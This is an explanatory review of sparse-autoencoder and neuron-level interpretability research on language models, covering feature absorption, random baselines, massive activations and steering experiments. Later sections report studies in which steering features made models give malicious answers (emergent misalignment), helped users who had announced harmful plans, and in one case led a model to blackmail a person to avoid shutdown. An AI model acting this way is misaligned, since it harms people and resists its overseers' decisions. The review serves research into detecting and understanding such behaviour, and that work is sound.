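Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a more crowded test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave 3,200 concepts random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 concepts active in each example, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity. When all the concepts were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the concepts. One of these, the BatchTopK SAE, limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of on each token. It had a good match for only 3 concepts, meaning a feature whose cosine similarity with the concept (the dot product of the two directions after scaling both to length 1) was above 0.8.

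The TopK result shows that the data contained enough information to find the concepts. The other designs learned different dictionaries that rebuilt the data fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues think that a strict limit on every example allows fewer such alternatives.

They then made some concepts much rarer than others, as in real text, with frequencies from about 3 in a million to about 6%. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE found 43% of the concepts and the other three found 7–9%, and nearly all the concepts they found were among the most frequent. This is a bad sign for safety work, because the behaviours of most concern may be rare in an SAE's training text.

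How far the result applies to real models depends on how many concepts they represent per dimension. Earlier toy tests typically used about two, compared with 32 here. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of the earlier tests and found that a plain SAE recovered the concepts almost perfectly if the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. Korznikov and colleagues made their concepts independent, and argue that the correlations in real networks would make the task harder. They don't prove this in general, but one common kind of correlation does make concepts harder to recover, even when their directions don't overlap.

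### Feature absorption

Some concepts imply others. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "the word short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The token "short" gives the activation p + c. Two features, one for each concept, rebuild it exactly at strength 1 each and add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single feature with direction (p + c)/√2 also rebuilds it exactly, at strength √2, and adds only about 1.41.

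For this to work, the "starts with S" feature must be inactive on "short" but still activate on other words that start with S. An encoder row of p − c does this, since (p − c)·p = 1 and (p − c)·(p + c) = 0. The reconstruction is perfect on both kinds of token, and the penalty is lower than before. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this "feature absorption" because the narrow feature absorbs the direction of the broad one.

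Their proof shows that training can reach absorption gradually. Let δ run from 0 (separate features) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder rows are p − δc and c, and the decoder directions are p and c + δp. For every δ, the SAE reconstructs "short" exactly, with strengths 1 − δ and 1. If the penalty counts only the strengths, it is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1. If it also weights each strength by the length of its decoder direction, it is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41. Either way, every step towards absorption lowers the loss. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another feature, and Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE.

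They checked the argument with four concepts at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one concept occurred only together with a broader one, the SAE absorbed the broader concept into the narrower concept's feature. Crowding can't explain this, since the space had room for every concept. Partial absorption occurred even when the narrow concept appeared without the broad one 5% of the time. The broad feature still fired on tokens with both concepts, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

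The same thing happens in real models. Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using the SAEs that Google DeepMind published for it. One SAE has a feature that seems to detect tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-tokens it fires on, was 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects its first letter. A feature that responds to variants of "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's "starts with S" direction.

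To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and ablated one feature at a time. Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other. After they removed the probe's direction from that feature, ablating it had no significant effect. Ablating the "starts with S" feature would therefore change nothing on this token, while ablating the "short" feature would also remove knowledge of the word's first letter.

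Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some that they trained on two other small models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, and no SAE matched the linear probe at detecting first letters. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. They also tried to make the model name a different first letter by switching off one letter's feature and switching on another's. The best SAEs often succeeded on average, but the edit changed the model's answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others.

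First letters are a convenient test because the correct answer is always known. Many safety concepts have the same structure, with a broad category such as deception and narrower kinds within it. If an SAE has a feature for one of those kinds, its general deception feature may not activate on examples of that kind, and the top-activating texts won't reveal the gap. The spelling experiments don't measure how often this happens with deception.

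### Random baselines

Another way to get a known answer is to randomise part of the system. If an SAE with random parts scores as well as a fully trained one, the score is no evidence that training found real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed all the decoder directions at random values. In another, they did the same with the encoder rows, which determine when each feature fires. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

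In the causal editing test, the experimenter might, for example, encode the token "Paris", replace some feature values with those for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features per token.

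| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the soft-frozen SAE reached 88% accuracy on detection scoring, compared with 90% for the trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features still scored above 70%.

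Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. The version that comes closest on detection does badly on editing, and the one that matches on editing is worse at detection. Across several layers, models and SAE types, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. The frozen directions' score of 0.55 on editing is only slightly better than that of an edit that changed nothing, which would score about 0.5 because it would preserve every other fact.

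The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with almost any concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is a close match. The researchers calculate that there is practically no chance of any soft-frozen direction being able to match a given concept exactly, but this doesn't rule out close matches. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the similarity a direction can reach to about 0.31, and the editing score still fell only to 0.68. The results therefore still support the weaker conclusion that a dictionary can do well on this test when every one of its directions is far from the concept it seems to represent. This is partly because the test trains a mask to pick a useful set of features from tens of thousands, whereas clamping relies on one.

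When Korznikov and colleagues let a probe use the best five features instead of one, the trained SAEs led the best random baseline by only 3–8%. This result addresses the possible objection that groups of features, not single ones, carry the meaning. They also respond that people label and steer features one at a time. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

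Heap and colleagues kept the SAE intact and randomised the language model. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, they scored the labels of 100 features by fuzzing. They reported the scores as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. A control that gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared scored close to 0.5.

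A random network can produce readable features because its input already has structure. If an activation is Dx, where the columns of D are concept directions and x has few nonzero entries, multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives (WD)x, which has the same few active concepts in new directions. An SAE can find these directions, so a label such as "fires on the word 'the'" can be accurate without describing anything the network learned.

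Features in the random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while the later layers of the trained models had features that responded to a wider range of tokens. The label scores didn't reflect this difference. Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken's team could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers by their features' label scores, and another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may find real computation in trained models, but a high average label score can't show that they have.

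### A suppressed concept can survive

Turning a concept off can remove it from a network's output while the network still represents it internally. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a small network that compresses 16 concepts into 4 dimensions and then reconstructs them. They gave two of the concepts, A and B, opposite directions.

Removing B's direction from the four-dimensional activation made B undetectable, but more than doubled the error on A. Under superposition, a linear edit, which multiplies every activation by the same matrix, can't avoid some damage of this kind. For example, if three concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, B = −(A + C), so a linear edit that leaves A and C unchanged must leave B unchanged too. Ablating an SAE feature avoids this limit because the encoder's ReLU makes the edit nonlinear, and the edit acts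 only where the feature fires. But ablation removes B only as well as the feature detects it, and absorption can make a feature miss cases.

The researchers next left the activation alone and trained the output for B towards zero. Across 30 networks, the average AUROC for detecting B from its output fell from 0.853 to 0.504. Restoring a single number, B's old output offset, raised it to 0.820, because the signal for B was still present below the ReLU's threshold. The recovery was only partial. Across 100 networks, the restored output detected about 36% of the inputs containing B, with false alarms on about 1% of the others.

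The result changed when the encoder could train as well. B's contribution to the activation almost vanished, and restoring the offset gave an AUROC of only 0.501. Training the other 15 outputs was enough to cause this, because B interfered with them and shrinking its contribution reduced their errors. A linear probe did little better than chance, but a nonlinear probe reached 0.722. So neither a silent output nor a failed linear probe proves that a network has forgotten something. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models forget in the same way. Their repair also needs a saved copy of the old offset, which an attacker may not have.

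### Interference weights

Even a perfect dictionary would not make a network's connections easy to read. The strength of a direct connection between two parts of a transformer is the dot product of the direction one part writes and the direction the other reads. Because these directions overlap, many parts have connections that serve no purpose, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. An earlier note in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal for this research, suggested that researchers may only be able to analyse a whole model at once if they can ignore such weights.

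The team trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out every direct connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the output with the strongest direct connection from "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. It does little harm in practice because the model's other paths outweigh it. Similarly, a feature for the endings of French and other European words has its strongest output connections to Arabic script.

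To separate useful connections from interference, Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changes the model's output and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. A connection's size was a poor guide to either. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3, but still left about 100 million connections, over 30 times the number of parameters in the original model. The connections with the most effect were overwhelmingly helpful, as expected after training.

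Steering could make interference worse, since clamping a feature to a large value also strengthens the harmful connections that other paths normally outweigh. The study didn't test this, and its most accurate measurements require too much computation for large models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic researchers had already found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected interference there too, but had no direct evidence.

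## What the features of real models represent

The correct set of features in a large model is unknown, so researchers describe the features they find and look for signs of what the dictionary has missed or distorted.

### The catalogues of 2024

The first large catalogue came from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton's team found features for people, places, points of grammar and abstract ideas such as inner conflict. Many responded to a concept in whatever form it appeared. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the bridge's name in several languages and on photographs of it, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. A feature for errors in code fired on bugs in several programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Features that pointed in similar directions usually had related meanings, and the bridge feature's neighbours included features for Alcatraz and the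 1906 San Francisco earthquake.

Templeton's team found safety-related features for security holes and backdoors in code, racism, gender bias, flattery, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. The backdoor feature also fired on pictures of hidden cameras. The team warned against reading much into the existence of such features. A model has to recognise all these subjects to predict internet text, so even a completely honest model would probably have a deception feature.

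To check the labels of a few features, the team asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well each text that activated a feature fitted its label. The texts covered the whole range of activation strengths. Strong activations mostly earned the top score, and weaker ones often scored lower. This is good evidence about the features the researchers had picked as examples, but little evidence about the millions of others.

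OpenAI published its GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million features a few weeks later. Its selected examples included features for human flaws, rising prices, rhetorical questions and algebraic rings. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024), reports that many features had no clear pattern or also fired on texts unrelated to their apparent concept, and that the researchers had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

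Newer dictionaries cover more parts of a model, and outside researchers can use many of them. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) has over 400 SAEs, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2 (2025), covers the Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the versions trained for chat. It also contains transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE rebuilds a single activation. Researchers can use transcoders to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

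### Missing concepts and lost compute

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton's team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it occurred in the training text. A dictionary with N live features had about an even chance of including a concept that occurred once in N tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion, roughly 80 times as many, to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

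A search for boroughs works only because people already know the list. Reconstruction error gives a broader measure, and researchers can express it as lost training compute, as Gao's team did for GPT-4. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a series of forum notes, estimates that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream at one layer usually reduces the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Following features through a network requires inserting several SAEs at once, which may reduce performance further.

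Most SAE papers reported the damage as a rise in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, which makes the damage look small. Bushnaq pointed out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, since a good model needs far more extra compute than a bad one to improve by the same amount. A dictionary that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 study, agreed that lost compute was the better measure. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also agreed but said it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss to compute.

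Lost compute measures how much is missing but doesn't identify what. The missing part could be rare facts that no safety team needs, or it could include the concept the team is looking for.

### Features that split

Making the dictionary larger adds missing concepts, but it also splits some existing features into several. In the one-layer model that Bricken's team studied, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Similarly, the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

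If splitting eventually stopped, the final features might be the model's basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. When they moved features from large dictionaries into small ones, some added information that the small dictionary lacked, and others were finer versions of features it already had. They then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into features for scientist, Germany and famous person. So a small dictionary is incomplete, and the features in a large one are still not basic units.

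A developer therefore has no natural choice of dictionary for an intervention. Ablating one of eleven San Francisco features leaves the other ten in place, while ablating the single broad feature from the smallest dictionary may also remove things the developer wanted to keep.

### Dictionaries that depend on the seed

The dictionary also depends on the seed, which sets the random numbers used to start training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and varied only the seed. Only about 30% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in another. SAEs with a penalty on the strengths agreed more than TopK SAEs did at similar sparsity.

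The disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because the features that do recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text (Gerasimov et al., 2026, cited by Delisle and Tan). The features that don't recur still span largely the same regions of activation space in each run, so two dictionaries may describe one region with different sets of directions. A monitor can still work if each dictionary has some feature that fires on the right texts. The differences are more troubling for clamping, because a clamp pushes along one direction, and a different seed would often have produced a different one.

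Finding the same features with different seeds wouldn't prove that they are correct, either. Feature absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so the same error can appear in separate runs.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE features with similar directions and looked at the activations that each group reconstructed. The activations for the days of the week lay roughly on a circle, in order, and those for the months formed another circle. Two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, used these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When the researchers moved an activation to another day's place on the circle, the answer changed to match.

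If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart (360/7), and moving forward two days is a turn of about 103 degrees. An SAE can give each day its own feature with an accurate label, but the seven labels omit the order of the days, which the model uses in its calculations.

Steering along one of these features can also produce the wrong day. Suppose the activation is at Monday and an experimenter adds the Wednesday direction at equal strength. The sum points halfway between them, at Tuesday. A stronger push would bring the activation closer to Wednesday, but it would also move it further outside the circle, where no ordinary text puts it. The right intervention is a rotation in the plane, which an experimenter could not find from the list of features alone.

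### Massive activations

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan showed that two standard ways of judging a dictionary can mislead. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few entries of an activation vector, often at the first token of a text. Later layers use these values to direct attention to tokens where it will have little effect. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan tested, 70–99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

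An SAE can rebuild that direction almost perfectly and still miss much of everything else. Let w be the share of the variance along PC1, and let U be the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. Then

U_total = w · U_PC1 + (1 − w) · U_rest

If w is close to 1 and the SAE handles PC1 well, both terms are tiny even when U_rest is large. For Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total variance.

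Massive activations also distort the ranking of features by importance, which researchers usually measure by ablating each feature and seeing how much the model's loss rises. If p is a unit vector along PC1 and q is any unit vector perpendicular to it, an SAE can rebuild the activation cp with one feature, p, at strength c, or with two features, (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, each at strength c/√2, because their q parts cancel. Training a TopK SAE doesn't favour the single feature as long as there is room for both, because it doesn't penalise strength. Infinitely many such combinations exist, so each seed gives a different one.

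Ablating one of the two features leaves c(p − q)/2, which has lost half of p and gained a large amount of −q that doesn't reflect the text. In several models, Delisle and Tan found that this failure to cancel caused 88–100% of the average damage from ablating a top-ranked feature. These features looked important mainly because removing them broke a cancellation that the SAE itself had introduced. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 picked at random.

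They fix this by removing the PC1 part from each activation, training the SAE on what is left, and adding the PC1 part back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and inserting the SAE did up to 44% less damage to the model. Adding a penalty on strengths to a TopK SAE had a similar effect on the ranking in GPT-2, because the penalty is 1.41c for the pair above but only c for the single feature.

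The repair mostly fixes the top of the ranking. Across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of features recurred, about the same as before the repair. Error outside PC1 fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested. The two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 was less dominant, never had the ranking problem. Neither did SAEs that use a ReLU and a penalty on feature strengths, the design behind the Claude 3 Sonnet catalogue. The top of the ranking is still the part that matters for intervening on a model, because people look there for features to change.

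### Cammarata's case for neurons

Many of these problems come from the SAE, which researchers use because they think the model's own neurons are unreadable. Nick Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong diagnosis of why neurons looked confusing, and that researchers can study neurons directly.

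Cammarata begins with the evidence that first persuaded him of superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 that spreads a car signal across neurons that mainly detect dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the signal there to save space, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives another of his corrections: an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape that they share.

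He also retrained InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data but adding changes that engineers have since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts against the idea that networks store unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

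For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He counts the positive and negative outputs of each neuron separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. He credits the difference to better tools and more modern models, and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

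He warns against taking the percentages too precisely, because they depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations that seemed unrelated occurred where the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it used only earlier text.

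He argues that most of the remaining confusion comes from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect offshoots of what it already detects, then offshoots of those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic. If recursive generalization produced this mixture, a researcher can discover the reason for each step, whereas a mixture produced by superposition would be arbitrary and reveal almost nothing about the network.

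The evidence from training is stronger than the audit because it shows how a neuron developed from "iy" to "do it yourself", and so how the two are connected. An auditor who sees only the end result can invent a connection between almost any two things, so the 90% figure depends on how strictly the auditor judges what is related.

If Cammarata is right, neurons avoid several of the problems above. They leave no reconstruction error, and a second training run cannot replace them with different ones. But they do not remove the problem of size, since his own car neuron splits as the network grows, or interference in the residual stream. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each writing in one fixed direction into a stream of 5,120 dimensions. With 320 neurons per dimension, those directions have to overlap, however clear each neuron's function is. A neuron with related offshoots also gives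 only imprecise control, because suppressing it to target "iy" would also suppress "do it yourself".

### The critics and the first tests

MIT Technology Review collected several objections, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) says he thinks the claim "stretches 'readable' too far". Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far,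 and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles whose job people can name, whereas Hilton's is about how the whole model works. People could accurately name every part of a model and still be unable to explain most of how it works.

Measurements that Goodfire published in November weakened Potts's objection somewhat. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. Given a written description of a neuron, another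 model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, and could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues say, however, that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

These results are strong for the largest activations and weaker elsewhere. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it will be unrelated to the neuron. By Bushnaq's reasoning, even a 2.9% rise in loss could correspond to a large amount of training compute. The forum author testingthewaters (2026) observes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret.

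*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the ablation test to 23 open models to measure how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that aren't mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. The test doesn't address Cammarata's 90%, because a model can need many neurons that each have one job. But it shows why readable neurons are not enough to explain complex behaviour. An auditor with a perfect label for each of 286,000 neurons would still have to work out what they do together. A single narrow behaviour may involve far fewer neurons, and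 a 2025 study by the research group Transluce, which inneratom-ai cites, found that circuits built from neurons can be both small and accurate.

### What a neuron detects and what it writes

A description of when a neuron fires can also miss what the neuron contributes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The texts look unrelated, and the automatic label, based on when the neuron activates, does not mention John. Judged by its output, the neuron has a single clear function. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

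Their study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved represent something related to that fact. Someone could therefore label one of these neurons correctly, switch it off, and see no change in the answer.

Researchers made a similar mistake about the car signal in InceptionV1. They found that the dog neurons received the signal and concluded that the network used it, which was wrong on Cammarata's account. The texts that activate a feature can look the same whether the feature causes the behaviour in its label, merely accompanies it, or is one of many interchangeable causes. Researchers have to change the feature to distinguish these cases.

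## Experiments that change one feature

Golden Gate Claude, which described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, is still the best-known case of researchers changing a single feature. In another test of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, Anthropic's researchers asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The model normally answered "Walk", but when the researchers clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge". That October, Anthropic (2024) called such results promising but said it had open questions to answer before it could be confident about feature steering.

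A fixation on a bridge is harmless and easy to spot. Later experiments changed behaviour that matters more for safety and measured the change across many prompts.

### A refusal feature behind wrong answers

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku treats users who say they mean harm, and reported the results in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes from Anthropic. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

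The model still represented the right answer. In 93% of cases, a feature that marks correct answers fired more strongly on the right option than on the wrong one. The problem was in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and it copies most from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Some heads normally pick out the correct option this way. After a harmful statement, a refusal feature contributed to the query and harm-detection features contributed to the keys. The combination lowered the correct option's score, so the heads often picked the wrong option.

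On ordinary text, this refusal feature activates when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering the feature negatively restored accuracy to 93%. Changing only the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers gave the same result, which supports the proposed mechanism.

Goel and colleagues' account didn't predict every edit correctly. If harm detection draws attention away from the correct option, turning it down there should bring the attention back, but this did not work consistently. Turning it up on the wrong option did raise accuracy, to 81%. They suggest that the model may detect harm across many layers, so changing one feature is not enough. They also found that part of the reconstruction error interacts with the refusal feature in ways they had not worked out.

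This is better evidence than a bridge demonstration because the researchers proposed a mechanism and then measured the effect of interfering with it. But they used the same 129 questions to find and test the feature, and they asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. The edit also made the model more helpful to people who had announced harmful plans, which shows that an intervention can successfully control a model's behaviour and still make the model less safe.

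### A persona feature behind broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset. If the dataset contains only insecure code, a model can start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also produced the effect by fine-tuning the model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

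The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's middle layer. First they ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and chose 1,000 features mainly by how much their average activation had risen. Then they steered the original model with each of these features. For the most promising ones, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and they kept the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment.

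Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature "toxic persona". The texts that activate it most are mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also activates on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced malicious answers in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant ones because they make bad advice more likely, which also brings out those characters' other habits.

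The result seems to extend beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By steering single features, they raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62% and lowered the rate in misaligned models almost to normal.

Wang's team interpreted the features only after measuring their effects, so the experiment shows that single features can change broad behaviour, but not that labels help people find those features. Two of the ten features had the labels "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration", and someone searching the labels for the cause of malicious behaviour would probably not have started with either.

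The features also had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more false statements, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce false statements. No single feature reproduced the mixture of misbehaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models. The toxic persona feature is therefore an important cause of emergent misalignment, but it doesn't account for all of it.

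### Similar features with different effects

Two features can do different things even when the usual evidence for their labels is almost identical. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features, from a transcoder rather than an SAE, that both fire on the word "green" and promote words for green. Both also fire when someone asks the model for the colour of grass in one word. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changes nothing.

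The two features differ in which later features they feed. The one that changes the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connects mostly to features for hex codes, which specify colours as numbers on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. Its "green" label was accurate but didn't specify when the feature affects the answer.

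Goel and colleagues then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group able to change the answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 means it always put the right feature first and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the top-activating texts. Adding the words that each feature promotes and the later features it feeds improved the score to 0.355. The top-activating texts, which labels are usually based on, were therefore barely better than guessing, and the extra information helped only modestly. The test is hard because the researchers chose features that look alike, but an auditor choosing among many features for deception would have the same difficulty.

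One of their examples concerns safety. In a fictional scenario, an AI system learns that it will be shut down and that it could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers tried turning up several features related to desperation, and only one made the model blackmail the person. Judging by the later features, that one was about acting on desperation, while the others were about discussing it.

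### Reading inputs and writing outputs

These differences are possible because training does not require a feature's encoder row, which determines when the feature fires, to have the same meaning as its decoder direction.

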